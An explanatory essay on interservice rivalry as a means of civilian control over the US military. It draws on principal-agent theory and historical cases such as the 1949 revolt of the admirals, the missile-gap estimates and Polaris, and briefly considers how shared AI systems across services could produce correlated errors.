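# Interservice rivalry as a tool of civilian control, and what unified AI-run forces would do to it

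## Armed services, civilian overseers and three kinds of unification

Interservice rivalry is competition between the branches of a country's armed forces for money, missions and standing. Politicians and reformers have mostly regarded it as waste, but some students of civil–military relations think it helps civilians control the military. Elected leaders and their appointees usually know less about war than the officers they direct, and they can use the rivalry to learn things that no single branch would volunteer. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence to sort intelligence and draft plans. If the branches came to depend on the same AI systems, civilians might no longer learn these things from the rivalry, even if the branches competed as hard as before. How much this matters depends on how the rivalry helps civilians.

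### A meeting in Austin, 1966

In Austin, Texas, on 6 December 1966, President Lyndon Johnson met Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defence, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a committee of the heads of the services under a chairman. McNamara and the chiefs had agreed on all but five items in the next defence budget. One was Nike-X, a system for shooting down incoming Soviet missiles. The State Department's *Draft Notes of Meeting* (1966) show the chairman, General Earle Wheeler, speaking for all the chiefs. He wanted to start building Nike-X around 25 cities, at about $10 billion over ten years, and thought it might save 30 to 50 million lives in a nuclear war. McNamara objected that the Soviet Union would add weapons until it could do as much damage as before, leaving both countries poorer and no safer.

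Johnson asked what explained the difference in judgment. The chiefs' unanimity did not help him answer that, because a unanimous recommendation looks the same to a president however it was reached. Senior officers may agree because each studied the evidence and came to the same view, because they traded support for one another's projects, or because they decided to close ranks.

There is good evidence that the chiefs were closing ranks. According to their official history, *JCS and National Policy, 1965-1968*, Wheeler had the chiefs present a united front to discourage McNamara and his civilian analysts from intruding on military business. By Rearden's count in *The Role and Influence of the Chairman* (2011), the chiefs sent up 47 papers with split recommendations in 1964, 40 in 1965 and seven in 1966.

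Some of that fall was probably real agreement. Wainstein (1970), in *Staff Report on Joint Chiefs of Staff Decision-Making*, credits the Vietnam War and McNamara's harshness with drawing the chiefs together. But he also writes that they usually settled awkward disputes by recommending at least part of what each chief wanted: "The Chiefs can always agree on more for everybody". Civilians sometimes recognized that the chiefs' agreement was weak. When the chiefs formally backed an Army request, McNamara's deputy Cyrus Vance told the president, in *Memorandum From the Deputy Secretary of Defense (Vance) to President Johnson*, that "their support is lukewarm."

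McNamara did have other sources to draw on. In Austin he cited an intelligence estimate and an Air Force study, both of which held that the Soviet Union would have to respond to an American missile defence, although the head of the Air Force, who was in the room, sided with Wheeler. A month later Johnson called in five scientists who were current or former government advisers. The White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967) records all five opposing the chiefs' plan. But McNamara had no senior officer willing to oppose it. In September 1967 he announced a limited system to defend against China. Brookings' *The ABM Puzzle* (2006) recounts that his speech argued mostly against missile defence. The National Security Archive attributes the decision to pressure from Congress and the Joint Chiefs.

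The debate over missile defence had gone quite differently nine years earlier. In November 1957 the Army proposed turning its anti-aircraft missiles into a missile defence for $6.7 billion. According to *Advice and Dissent*, by the next day the press was reporting on an Air Force paper that cast doubt on the Army's system. A few days later the Air Force announced a missile defence of its own. The Air Force was not a neutral critic, but the defence secretary knew from the dispute that the Army's plan was open to question, and had uniformed experts who would help question it.

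The difficulty persisted after the Cold War. According to Brooks (2020), in *Paradoxes of Professionalism*, top commanders pressed President Barack Obama during the 2009 review of Afghanistan strategy to send more troops for a full counterinsurgency campaign, and were not swayed by the alternatives.

### Services, doctrine, and who gets what

A service is a separately organised branch of the armed forces, such as an army or navy, with its own budget, careers and missions. The United States has the Army, the Navy, the Air Force, the Marine Corps and, since 2019, the Space Force. The Coast Guard is also a service, but in peacetime it belongs to the Department of Homeland Security. A service need not have its own department. The Marine Corps is part of the Department of the Navy, and the Space Force is part of the Department of the Air Force.

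Rearden explains that since a 1958 law, American military orders have run from the president and the defence secretary straight to commands that draw on several services. The service chiefs train and equip the forces but do not command them in war. The services therefore compete largely over what to buy, whom to promote, and which service will have which job in the next war.

Doctrine is a military organisation's settled view of how it will fight and with what forces. Vietnam shows how far the services' doctrines can diverge over a single war. The Army wanted to emphasise land operations, the Air Force wanted heavier bombing, and the Navy and Marine Corps were somewhere in between. All of them wanted a stronger effort than President Johnson would authorise, but they disagreed about what form it should take.

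The official division of military tasks among the services is called roles and missions. A service's whole future can depend on it. After 1945 the Navy feared that a strategy built on nuclear bombing would leave it with nothing important to do, and it planned a very large aircraft carrier to claim part of the nuclear mission. In April 1949 the defence secretary, Louis Johnson, sided with the Army and the Air Force and cancelled the ship. Services also fight to avoid missions. *Movement and Maneuver*, a RAND Corporation study (Zimmerman, Jackson and colleagues, 2019), found that the Marine Corps spent most of four years after 2001 arguing against having its own special operations command, although it stood to gain significant money from one.

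The services compete for money through the defence budget. Each service drafts a spending programme, the defence secretary's office cuts and combines the drafts, and Congress votes the money. When the total is fixed, one service's gain is another's loss, which gives each a reason to find fault with the others and makes agreement hard to reach. In 1949 General Dwight Eisenhower, as temporary head of the chiefs, could not persuade the services to keep their combined requests under the planned ceiling. Zimmerman and colleagues report that readily available wartime funding, along with pressure to cooperate, made the contest for resources less zero-sum. They still rank the services as the most powerful organisations in American defence, though with a smaller lead since the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 strengthened the joint institutions above them.

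### Directing people who know more than you

In economics, a principal–agent problem arises when one party, the principal, must direct another, the agent, who knows more and wants something different. The political scientist Peter Feaver built a theory of civilian control on this idea in *Armed Servants* (2003), with civilians as the principal and the military as the agent. In his account, officers obey when they expect civilians to catch and punish disobedience. Samuel Huntington's older theory relied on professional norms to keep officers obedient.

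Feaver borrows the word "shirking" from the study of business, where it means working less than one's pay deserves. Officers seldom want to work less. As Sulmasy and Yoo (2007), in *Challenges to Civilian Control of the Military*, explain in their account of the theory, officers who shirk are pursuing their own preferred policy, or more freedom to set policy, against what civilians want. Two gaps in civilian knowledge make this possible:

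- **Hidden information** is what officers know before a decision and civilians do not, such as how many troops an operation needs. An officer who dislikes the operation can inflate the number.
- **Hidden action** is what officers do afterwards, out of civilian sight. They can carry out an order so slowly that it lapses.

The military can shirk in this sense without disobeying any order. Feaver's example is the American military's reorganisation after Vietnam. It made the military rely so much more on reserves that a president could hardly use force abroad without calling them up, which left civilians with fewer choices. The change was expected to make presidents win broad public support before going to war.

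The theory comes down to one inequality. Let W be what the military gains by following civilian policy, and S what it gains by following its own. Let d be the chance that civilians discover the shirking, q the chance that they punish it once they know, and C the cost of the punishment to the military. The military complies when

W > S − (d × q × C)

Suppose the military values shirking 10 units more than compliance, punishment would take away 40 units, and civilians punish half of the shirking they discover. They must then discover more than half of all shirking for compliance to be the better choice. The chance of discovery, the chance of punishment and its severity are multiplied together, so a high value for one cannot make up for a near-zero value for another. Sulmasy and Yoo apply this reasoning to the Clinton years. In their account, modern communications let civilians watch operations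 closely, to the point of picking bombing targets in the Kosovo campaign, but President Bill Clinton was too weak politically to punish a figure such as General Colin Powell. President Harry Truman's dismissal of General Douglas MacArthur in 1951 is the standard example of civilians carrying out a punishment.

Civilians can raise d in two main ways. The first is "police patrols", which are hearings, investigations and budget reviews. Patrols take a lot of work because somebody has to search everywhere, including places where nothing is wrong. The second is "fire alarms", which are complaints from third parties such as journalists and think tanks. Alarms take civilians little work because the complainant has already done the searching, and they need only check what the complainant reports.

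Sulmasy and Yoo list interservice rivalry separately, as a check inside the military, but it can also work as an unusually good alarm. A rival service employs people who understand the weapons, hold the clearances and have a stake in the outcome. That stake may also lead a service to raise false alarms to win a mission, as critics could fairly have suspected the Air Force of doing in 1957. Civilians can therefore use a complaint to decide where to look, but not as proof that something is wrong. Services may also collude, agreeing openly or tacitly not to expose or undercut each other before civilians. Collusion lowers d and is hard to detect, because civilians would also expect silence if nothing were wrong.

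In *Four Guardians* (2018), Jeff Donnithorne objects that Feaver's theory treats the military as a single agent, when the United States has several services with different cultures and preferences. Donnithorne also separates the stage at which officers advise from the stage at which they carry out a decision. In *#Reviewing Four Guardians*, published by The Strategy Bridge, the Army strategist Jim Golby complains that the book never follows the point through. Having several services might help civilians at the advice stage, if they can pit the services against one another, but hurt them after the decision, if several services find it easier to escape oversight.

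### Three mechanisms under one name

The claim that rivalry serves civilian control bundles together three mechanisms, and they can fail separately.

The best-known argument for interservice rivalry is that rivals reveal information. Harvey Sapolsky holds that the Army and Air Force might disclose weaknesses that the Navy would hide (summarised in Wilson Quarterly's *Let 'Em Fight*). For this to work, the rival must know something relevant from its own sources and expect to gain by saying it. The secretary must also be able to tell a sound criticism from a self-serving one.

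Rivals may also compete by innovating. A service that fears losing a mission has reason to invent a better way of performing it, as the Navy did with the Polaris submarine missile in the 1950s. To do this, the service needs money it can reallocate and engineers it can direct, and civilians must be willing to give the mission to whichever service performs it best. This kind of competition can give civilians a second option even when no service criticises another.

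Mavericks, officers who reject the prevailing doctrine of their own service, can also give civilians the expertise to challenge it. This requires disagreement within a service, which is usually plentiful, but not a rival service. Wainstein described the Navy of 1970 as "really three Navies plus the Marine Corps", and noted that by the time a service's position reached the Joint Chiefs, it was already a compromise that muffled many strong views. Civilians can hear one of those views at full strength from a maverick, provided the officer can speak to them without ending his career or cares more about the argument than the career.

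### Three things "unification" can mean

Proposals to unify armed forces long predate computers. After the Second World War, the War Department wanted the services under one civilian secretary and a single military commander. The Navy preferred interlocking committees, and the National Security Act of 1947 was closer to the Navy's position. That argument was about organisation, but with AI, "unification" can also refer to the equipment through which the services share data, or to the software to which they delegate some of their thinking. Each kind of unification affects civilian control differently.

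Today's forces are AI-assisted, meaning that officers use AI for parts of planning and analysis. An AI-run force, in which AI systems do most of the planning, reporting and execution, is hypothetical. The evidence on rivalry comes from human-run forces, so any conclusions drawn from it about an AI-run force are inferences.

**A shared network** gives the services common data and a common channel for orders. In an AI command network, AI would also gather the data, propose plans and pass on orders across all services. The Pentagon's Maven system, which brings data from several services onto one AI-assisted platform, is a partial step in that direction. Budgets, promotions and missions can stay as separate as before, but the network changes who holds which facts. That could favour civilians if they can see the same data as the officers. It could also leave everyone with a single picture of events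 and nothing to compare it with.

**A merged organisation** puts budgets, careers and missions under one command. This directly changes officers' motives, because an officer whose promotion depends on a single hierarchy gains little by embarrassing another part of it. Canada merged its army, navy and air force in 1968, decades before a common AI system was possible.

**A common AI model** means that the services' tools all run on the same trained system, which turns data into forecasts, summaries and plans. A single-vendor force is one whose AI systems all use one company's models. The danger specific to a common model is correlated error, the tendency of two advisers to be wrong about the same things at the same time. The Air Force study that McNamara cited in Austin was useful to him partly because it did not come out of the chiefs' joint paper. If one model had produced the analysis behind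 both, he would have learned much less from whether they agreed.

A force can have any one of these without the others. Services could share a network while each analysed the data with a model from a different company. A merged force could run several unconnected networks and buy models from several vendors. A common model on its own is the hardest to notice. An army, a navy and an air force with separate budgets and networks might each hire a different contractor to build its planning software, and all three contractors might build on the same company's model. The services would still criticise one another in front of Congress, and civilians would have little reason to suspect that the competing analyses shared a blind spot.

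## How rival services reveal what each would hide

Between the world wars, the American services fought most of their political battles against civilians. The Navy and the shipbuilding industry stood almost alone against both major parties over naval disarmament. The Army failed to get universal military service, then spent the 1920s quarrelling with educational, labour and religious groups over officer training for students. *Interservice Competition and the Political Roles of the Armed Services* (Huntington, 1961) contrasted this record with the years after 1945. It challenged the conventional view, which blamed rivalry for waste and weak central control and called for more unification.

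Huntington at first thought that rivalry had helped civilians, though he later changed his mind. Once an independent Air Force was competing for the same money, the admirals' most dangerous opponents were generals, and each side needed civilian backing to beat the other. Conflict among the services replaced conflict between the military and civilians. Huntington cited the sociologists Edward Ross and Lewis Coser, who thought that many crosscutting quarrels harm a society less than one deep one.

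Officers who are fighting one another resist civilians less, but civilians still have to work out which officers are right. Harvey Sapolsky, a political scientist at MIT, argued in 1996 that rival services help by revealing each other's weaknesses. According to Wilson Quarterly's summary of his article, he also thought civilians need "informed and powerful military allies", because generals and admirals who agree are very hard to beat in a Washington argument. A secretary who overrules one service with another's support is taking a side in a professional dispute, but one who overrules all of them, as McNamara tried to do over missile defence, looks like an amateur.

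Sapolsky admitted that this rivalry has a drawback. Services take their quarrels to Congress, retired officers, contractors and friendly reporters, which makes the secretary look like a bad manager. He nevertheless expected tight budgets to keep the services candid. In his 2008 letter *Turf battles*, he still complained that the services preferred logrolling, in which nobody criticises anybody else's plans.

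Tight budgets can lead services either to attack each other's programmes or to trade support for them. Szafranski (1996), in *Interservice Rivalry in Action*, quoted an unnamed admiral who compared Pentagon budgeting to a demolition derby, in which a service has to persuade others to kill someone else's programme to get its own through. Szafranski, an Air Force colonel, thought a service could also succeed by backing another's programme and collecting support for its own in return. In Britain, each of the three services attacked the other two ahead of a round of defence cuts, according to World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon* column. The column separates fights over money from fights over missions. Both help civilians find things to cut, but they differ in how well prepared they leave the forces.

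### Why a biased source can still be informative

Suppose a service has tested a missile and knows how reliable it is. It can show the secretary the test report or withhold it, but it cannot forge one. If it withholds the report, a naive secretary might assume average reliability, say 50 per cent. Any service with a better missile would then show its report, so silence should make the secretary assume a figure below 50, perhaps around 25. But then a service whose missile works 30 per cent of the time also gains by showing its report. As this reasoning repeats, eventually only a service with the worst possible missile has no reason to disclose, so a sceptical secretary learns nearly everything without a rival's help.

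This only works if the secretary knows that the test took place and which way the service leans. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition among interested parties helps a decision maker who is less informed or less shrewd than that. They found that competition is not enough in general, but it can make up for the decision maker's ignorance if the parties' interests are opposed strongly enough, because then the truth always helps somebody who can prove it. The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the condition as a requirement that at least one party want the facts known, whatever they are.

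The Navy can gain by revealing any flaw it sees in an Air Force bomber, but no service gains by correcting an inflated threat that raises every service's budget. This is the most serious theoretical objection to relying on rivalry, and Wainstein's remark that the chiefs could always agree on more for everybody suggests that the problem also arises in practice.

Flaws also have to be found before anyone can reveal them. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, considered why an employer might prefer two partisan investigators to a single neutral one. Suppose the employer sees only the final decision and has to tie the investigator's pay to it. An investigator who works hard and finds strong evidence on both sides leaves the decision where it started, as does one who did nothing, so the employer cannot tell them apart or reward the work. If each side has its own advocate, each advocate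 gains from evidence that moves the decision its way, so both have reason to search. But advocates also hide evidence that hurts their case. Applied to defence, this implies that the Navy may search harder for a bomber's faults than a neutral office of analysts would, but report what it finds much less fairly.

Rivalry therefore informs civilians only if the services have opposing interests on the point at issue, the rival can judge it competently from its own sources, civilians can check the claim, and the services are not colluding.

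A calculation shows how much the last condition matters. Suppose a service hides a flaw, and each rival independently has a 0.8 chance of finding and reporting it. With one rival, the flaw stays hidden 20 per cent of the time. With two, both have to miss it or keep quiet, so it stays hidden 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If the rivals all agree to keep quiet, the flaw stays hidden however many there are.

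Even a small risk of collusion does a lot of damage. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the two rivals have a deal, the flaw stays hidden with probability

0.1 + (0.9 × 0.04) = 0.136

That is more than three times the figure without collusion. Adding a third rival to the same arrangement lowers it only to about 10.7 per cent, and no number of rivals can lower it below 10 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the rivals fail independently. If their errors were correlated, a second or third rival would help less than calculated here.

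The 0.8 can also vary, depending on what a service risks by speaking. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) models several biased parties who may each hold their own piece of evidence and can reveal or hide it, but cannot lie. If neither revealing nor hiding carries a penalty, an extra party doesn't change how much the others reveal, and the decision maker gains another source. If revealing carries a penalty, each party reveals less when there are others.

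Suppose the Navy has mildly damaging evidence about a bomber, and using it would cause the Navy some trouble. If it stays quiet, the secretary will think better of the bomber than the Navy does. But the Navy expects that any evidence from the Army will, on average, move the secretary towards what the Navy privately believes. The Navy therefore gains less by speaking and is more inclined to avoid the trouble. This holds even when the other party has the opposite bias, so it does not depend on allies free-riding on one another. Kartik and colleagues show that the decision maker can be worse off with two opposed parties than with one. In the calculation above, a second rival does more harm than good if it cuts each rival's chance of reporting from 80 per cent to below about 55.

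The result reverses if a service loses something by hiding evidence rather than by disclosing it. A service that conceals bad news about its own missile expects a second source to move the secretary back towards the truth, so it gains less from concealment, and every party reveals more. The loss from concealment corresponds roughly to the punishment in Feaver's inequality, which suggests that rivalry and civilian punishment of concealment work better together than either does alone. Adding a service may achieve little where the services punish one another for disclosing evidence.

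Szafranski describes how a service that speaks out might face retaliation. General Merrill McPeak, then head of the Air Force, had used testimony to a government commission to challenge the Army and Navy directly over who should control which part of the battlefield. Szafranski thought the other services would see this as breaking the rules and feel free to attack the Air Force's F-22 fighter in return. Fear of such retaliation gives a service good reason to keep quiet. But once a service has spoken, its rivals' retaliation gives civilians more information, in this case about the F-22.

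### The revolt of the admirals, 1949

The United States cut its forces and military budgets by more than 80 per cent within three years of the end of the Second World War, according to the encyclopedia entry *Rivalry, Interservice*. The services fought fiercely over the remaining missions. The Navy's big carrier was cancelled in April 1949, while the Air Force was buying more B-36s, enormous bombers driven mainly by propellers and meant to carry atomic bombs from North America to the Soviet Union.

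The attack on the B-36 began badly. That spring an anonymous paper went round Congress alleging corruption in the plane's purchase. It implicated Louis Johnson, the defence secretary, who had been a director of the company that made the plane. At House Armed Services Committee hearings in August, a civilian aide in the Navy Department admitted writing the paper. The committee found no evidence for the charges.

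In October the committee opened a second round of hearings, on unification and strategy, and this time the Navy sent its experts. Admiral Arthur Radford called the B-36 a billion-dollar blunder. He and other officers testified that modern jet fighters could intercept it, and they questioned whether atomic attacks on cities would win a war. The press called their testimony the revolt of the admirals.

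Most of the conditions for useful rivalry were in place. The two services wanted the same money and were certainly not colluding. The Navy flew its own jet fighters and employed people who knew what it took to shoot down a bomber. Some of what the Navy said was also right. In May an interservice committee under an Air Force general, Hubert Harmon, had secretly concluded that the planned atomic offensive would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent but would not by itself force a surrender. Two years after the hearings, Soviet-built jets over Korea drove the B-29, an older and lower-flying propeller bomber, out of daylight raids. The B-36 never saw combat, so the evidence about it is only indirect.

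Congress had no way to check the services' claims. No public trial pitted a Navy jet against a B-36, which would have tested the central claim directly. The committee eventually decided that the Pentagon's own weapons evaluation group should judge the bomber. The admirals had also made themselves easy to discount. They condemned atomic bombing as a strategy while lamenting the loss of a carrier meant to launch atomic bombers, and that spring's scandal, which looked fabricated, still hurt their credibility.

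Exaggeration like this makes complaints less informative. Suppose one weapons programme in four has a serious flaw, and a rival service reports 80 per cent of the real flaws but also alleges flaws in half of the sound programmes. A complaint then raises the chance that a programme is seriously flawed from 25 per cent to only about 35 per cent.

The hearings also showed that officers can risk their jobs by speaking. Admiral Louis Denfeld, the head of the Navy, backed his officers before the committee and lost his job within weeks. The committee called his removal a reprisal and warned that it would discourage other witnesses. Rivalry also endangers secrecy, because whatever a service tells Congress through the newspapers also reaches foreign governments. Just before the October hearings, a Navy captain, John Crommelin, had passed confidential letters from senior admirals to the press. In the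 next big public dispute, the Army was accused of leaking. *The Roles and Missions Muddle*, a 1956 editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, mentions a newsman's report that the Army had divulged classified documents in a panic over attacks in the magazine, but doubts that the Army panicked so easily.

The dispute between the Air Force and the Navy eased when the Korean War increased defence spending. Congress kept buying B-36s and also paid for a new class of large carriers. Neither service had to destroy the other's programme to save its own any longer, which suited both of them but meant that civilians learned less from their arguments.

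### Counting Soviet missiles, 1958–1961

Historians can now settle the dispute over how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union had. It tested such a missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. In 1959 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that the missiles were being mass-produced. If the Soviet Union had hundreds ready to fire, it might destroy American bombers on the ground. American intelligence agencies had to estimate the number, and the armed services had a direct stake in the estimate.

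The Air Force ran the bombers and most of the long-range missile programme, so it stood to gain money at the expense of the Army and Navy from estimates of a large Soviet force. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection of essays and declassified documents, find that each service's position reflected beliefs about how the estimates would affect its share of the budget.

In August 1960 the agencies produced a national estimate containing three possible Soviet programmes, because they could not agree on one. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* has the text, with each agency's dissents in the footnotes. The CIA director took the middle projection, the Air Force the high one, and the Army and Navy the low one. Their figures for mid-1961 appear in the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).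 The table compares these projections with the revised estimate of September 1961 and Bird and Bird's later count of actual launchers.

| Soviet intercontinental missile launchers | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, August 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA director, August 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, August 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |
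| National estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 (as of September) | 75–125 |
| Later count | 4 | 91 |

Each service's bias matched its interests, and the services with a reason to estimate low came closer to the truth. The Soviet Union had four launchers in mid-1961. Those services' estimate was more than twelve times that number, and the Air Force's was fifty times. Averaging the two to correct for bias would have given 125. The actual number fits a later estimate published by the State Department, according to which the Soviet Union had deployed its bulky first missile at a single complex and put its effort into newer models.

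A president who saw estimates ranging from 50 to 200 could at least tell that the experts were guessing, which the CIA's 150 alone would not have shown. But rivals with opposite biases will bracket the truth only if they know enough between them, and in this case nobody knew enough.

One reason is that the rivals mostly had the same evidence. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) describes agencies that shared everything they had, encouraged discussion and invited dissent, but had no means of watching the areas where the missiles might be. With so little evidence, they turned to arguing about Soviet intentions. The Air Force's intelligence chief reasoned from Soviet doctrine, history and behaviour that Moscow would want outright military superiority and would build accordingly, and no other service could disprove this.

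The sharing was also less complete than the CIA's account suggests. In early 1960 the Air Force briefed the other agencies on its high estimate without sharing the data behind it, a long and closely held list of suspected launch sites. According to an internal CIA history in Bird and Bird's collection, the chairman of the interagency missile committee, Colonel Earl McFarland, had to demand the list from the Air Force, his own service. A working group under an Army officer then reviewed the evidence on about 95 locations. It confirmed one site, the known test range at Tyuratam. It rated no sites probable and four possible, could not settle twelve others, and judged the rest doubtful or negative. According to an intelligence history released by the Defense Department, the group's chairman told the CIA director, Allen Dulles, that Tyuratam was the only operational site.

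Rivalry worked here much as Sapolsky says it should. One service had a private basis for its claim, officers with other loyalties got to examine it, and very little of it held up under their scrutiny. Civilians could also draw an inference from the lack of a confirmed launch site away from the test range, since nobody had a stronger motive to produce one than the Air Force. CIA analysts added to the doubt by estimating, from what American contractors told them, that a big Soviet programme might need as many as 500,000 construction workers. There was no sign of anything on that scale.

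The Army drew roughly the right conclusion. In a footnote to the August 1960 estimate, its intelligence chief objected that much of the direct evidence suggested the missiles were not there, and that dismissing it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". Most of the other agencies thought they might have missed the missiles, since American spy planes had not covered large parts of the country. Even the Army joined the Navy in projecting 50, a higher figure than its own argument implied.

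Shared ignorance explains more of the error than the services' desire for money. All the services had some interest in making the Soviet Union look frightening, and they could have quietly agreed to keep their estimates high. But the CIA had no weapons to buy, and its estimate was three times the Army's and Navy's, which does not fit well with such an agreement.

Outside the classified estimates, the dispute did civilians in the administration more harm than good. Air Force generals said publicly that the Soviet Union could destroy America's retaliatory forces, and influential senators, including John Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, took up the claim. Leaked intelligence judgments gave President Eisenhower's opponents more material. When Dulles presented lower projections to the Senate in January 1960, Johnson, who was presiding, asked why the standard for measuring the threat had changed. Interservice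 rivalry had given legislators an alternative to the administration's figures, as defenders of rivalry would hope, but the legislators preferred the least accurate estimate.

New sources of information settled the matter, rather than one service's criticism of its rivals. In August 1960 a CIA reconnaissance satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by the U-2 spy plane had. In 1961 Colonel Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet officer spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. By May of that year the CIA had cut its estimate for mid-1961 to between 50 and 100 launchers, and conceded that a strict reading of the evidence could support fewer than 50. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) shows that the agencies lowered their estimate to between 10 and 25 in September. The Air Force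 dissented again, arguing that the first Soviet missile had performed too well for Moscow not to have deployed it in substantial numbers. It put the force at about 50, the figure the Army and Navy had backed a year earlier.

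## How competition for missions produces new doctrine

The fear of Soviet missiles that inflated the 1960 estimates also gave the Navy an opportunity. If those missiles could destroy American bombers on the ground, civilian leaders would want nuclear weapons that could survive an attack, and the Navy could hide some in submarines.

Competition for a mission usually starts when civilians signal, often through the budget, that the mission is open. A service that fears losing its place, or sees a chance to take another's, looks for a way of fighting that suits it better than it suits its rival. If civilians take the proposal seriously, the rival has to change its own plans to keep its share. Civilians can then end up with two new doctrines, including one from a service that had been content with its old doctrine.

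### Polaris and the Air Force's reply

President Eisenhower's strategy of massive retaliation threatened to answer communist aggression with nuclear bombing, most of which the Air Force would carry out. *The End of Overkill?* (Friedman, Preble and Fay, 2013) reports that the Air Force's share of the military budget rose from 33 to 45 per cent between 1954 and 1960, while the combined share of the Army and Navy fell from 65 to 51 per cent. Eisenhower said he hated interservice rivalry, but by holding down total spending and favouring one service, he gave the other two a strong reason to seek a bigger part in deterring the Soviet Union.

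The Navy needed several attempts. Kaplan (2014), in *Transitional Fossils of the Atomic Age*, describes two that failed. Regulus was a cruise missile with a range of 500 nautical miles, but a submarine had to surface to launch and guide it. Sea Master was a jet seaplane that could operate from coastal inlets, where Soviet aircraft would struggle to find it. The Navy cancelled it in 1959, after two crashes and large cost overruns. But while promoting the seaplane, naval officers had worked out a new argument that a force able to survive a surprise attack and then punish the attacker would prevent war, even if it could not disarm the enemy. In 1954 General Thomas White, the Air Force's second most senior officer, thought the seaplane a much greater threat to the Air Force's mission than any number of carriers.

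In 1956 the Navy began developing Polaris, a solid-fuel missile that a submarine could fire from under water. The first Polaris submarine went on patrol in November 1960 with 16 missiles. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, built a doctrine around the missile called finite deterrence, which held that the United States needed only enough secure weapons to inflict terrible damage in return. A 1957 Navy report, published in *How Much is Enough?* (Burr, 2009), estimated that ten delivered weapons would cause a quarter as many casualties as a hundred. Burke thought that about 40 submarines would be enough.

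Polaris gave civilians a reason to question the need for other forces. In early 1960 Eisenhower's budget director, Maurice Stans, heard that Polaris could destroy 232 targets, enough to destroy Russia. He asked why the country then needed its other long-range missiles, its bombers and its overseas bases. By his account, he was told that was someone else's problem.

The Air Force first tried to take over the submarines, proposing in 1959 that Strategic Air Command, which ran its bombers, control them. In his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, Kent recalls a superior telling him to stop running his division and concentrate on winning this dispute. The Air Force lost it, but won a separate dispute over how the services would draw up a joint nuclear war plan.

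The Air Force also changed its doctrine. Until 1960 its leaders had opposed limited nuclear attacks, arguing that restraint would hand the enemy the initiative. When Polaris threatened their mission, they began to promote a doctrine called counterforce, or "no cities". Some American missiles would destroy Soviet nuclear forces while sparing Soviet cities as far as possible, and others would stay in reserve to threaten the cities. This required accuracy, which submarines supposedly lacked, and the Air Force began to give accuracy priority in its next missile, the Minuteman II.

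Friedman and colleagues argue that Polaris was accurate enough to destroy most Soviet military targets of the early 1960s. The Navy wanted the missile to look unthreatening to Soviet forces, and the Air Force wanted it to look incapable of attacking them, so neither service had much reason to correct the impression that it was too inaccurate to hit such targets. Their rivalry gave civilians two doctrines to choose from, but it left this error in place.

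### Why Trident II did not start the same argument

The most direct test of the mechanism is Cote's *The politics of innovative military doctrine* (1996), a doctoral thesis that Sapolsky supervised at MIT. It compares Polaris with Trident II, the submarine missile that the Navy deployed at the end of the Cold War. The Navy developed both when national leaders worried that a Soviet attack could destroy the Air Force's land-based weapons. Cote judges that both were better than the bombers and land-based missiles of their day, but only Polaris led to a change in nuclear doctrine.

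Cote tests three explanations. The first is conflict between civilians and the military, in which civilians force change on reluctant officers. Small Wars Journal's *Contemporary American Military Innovation* attributes a theory of this kind to the political scientist Barry Posen, with civilian leaders driving most innovation from the top. The second is bargaining within a service, as in Stephen Rosen's theory of innovation. In the Navy, that would mean bargaining among groups such as submariners and carrier pilots. The third is competition between services.

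Cote finds a "strong causal link" between intense competition, the Navy's decision to develop the Polaris missile as an alternative to the Air Force's weapons, and later improvements that made the Air Force's weapons harder to destroy. These probably included the switch to solid fuel. Crews had to fuel the Air Force's first long-range missiles before launch, which was slow and dangerous, but its solid-fuel missiles could wait in silos, ready to fire. Friedman and colleagues, drawing on Cote, treat competition with the Navy as one reason for the switch.

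For Trident II, Cote finds only a "somewhat weaker correlation". By then the services routinely cooperated, the Navy presented its missile as a complement to the land-based force, and no comparable improvement in that force followed. Cote concludes that relations between the services explain the difference better than either of the other theories, and that civilian leaders can manipulate competition to produce new doctrine.

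The Navy could have used its Trident II missile to challenge the Air Force's land-based missiles. Trident II was as accurate as the Air Force's newest, the MX, and carried a more powerful warhead. This undercut the case for the triad of bombers, land-based missiles and submarines, because submarines could now hit the protected targets that had justified the other two. Friedman and colleagues argue that the Navy kept quiet about these capabilities for two reasons. The chiefs had learned under McNamara's control of military programmes to join forces against civilians. Each service could also count on a roughly stable share of the budget from the Kennedy years onwards, so winning the argument against the Air Force's missiles might have brought the Navy little extra money.

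The Navy's advocates kept to the truce. In the Naval Submarine League's *Trident Submarines the Strategic Triad's Strongest Leg*, the office of the admiral responsible for undersea warfare defended the submarines as part of the triad. *The end of the triad* (1989), which argued that the submarines had made the triad unnecessary, appeared in an arms-control magazine. No service was willing to back civilians who wanted to pursue that argument.

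### How much two cases can show

With only two cases, other differences between them might explain the result. When the Navy began work on Polaris, it had almost no role in long-range nuclear attack, but by the time of Trident II it had been doing the job for decades and had much less to gain. The Soviet threat was also disappearing. *The Trident Program and Strategic Policy* notes that President George H. W. Bush's administration cancelled both a plan to move MX missiles by rail and a new small land-based missile. Each would have made land-based missiles harder to hit. Their cancellation may owe more to the end of the Cold War than to good relations between the Navy and the Air Force.

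Civilians also played a larger part in the development of Polaris than interservice rivalry alone would suggest. Eisenhower had appointed a panel under James Killian, the president of MIT, to study how the country could survive a surprise attack. Friedman and colleagues report that the panel recommended a sea-based missile, and that the eventual move to solid fuel and better early warning followed its advice. This gives the theory that civilians drive innovation more support than Cote's conclusion allows. The two explanations can be combined, since a panel can identify a need but may depend on competition to make a service care about it.

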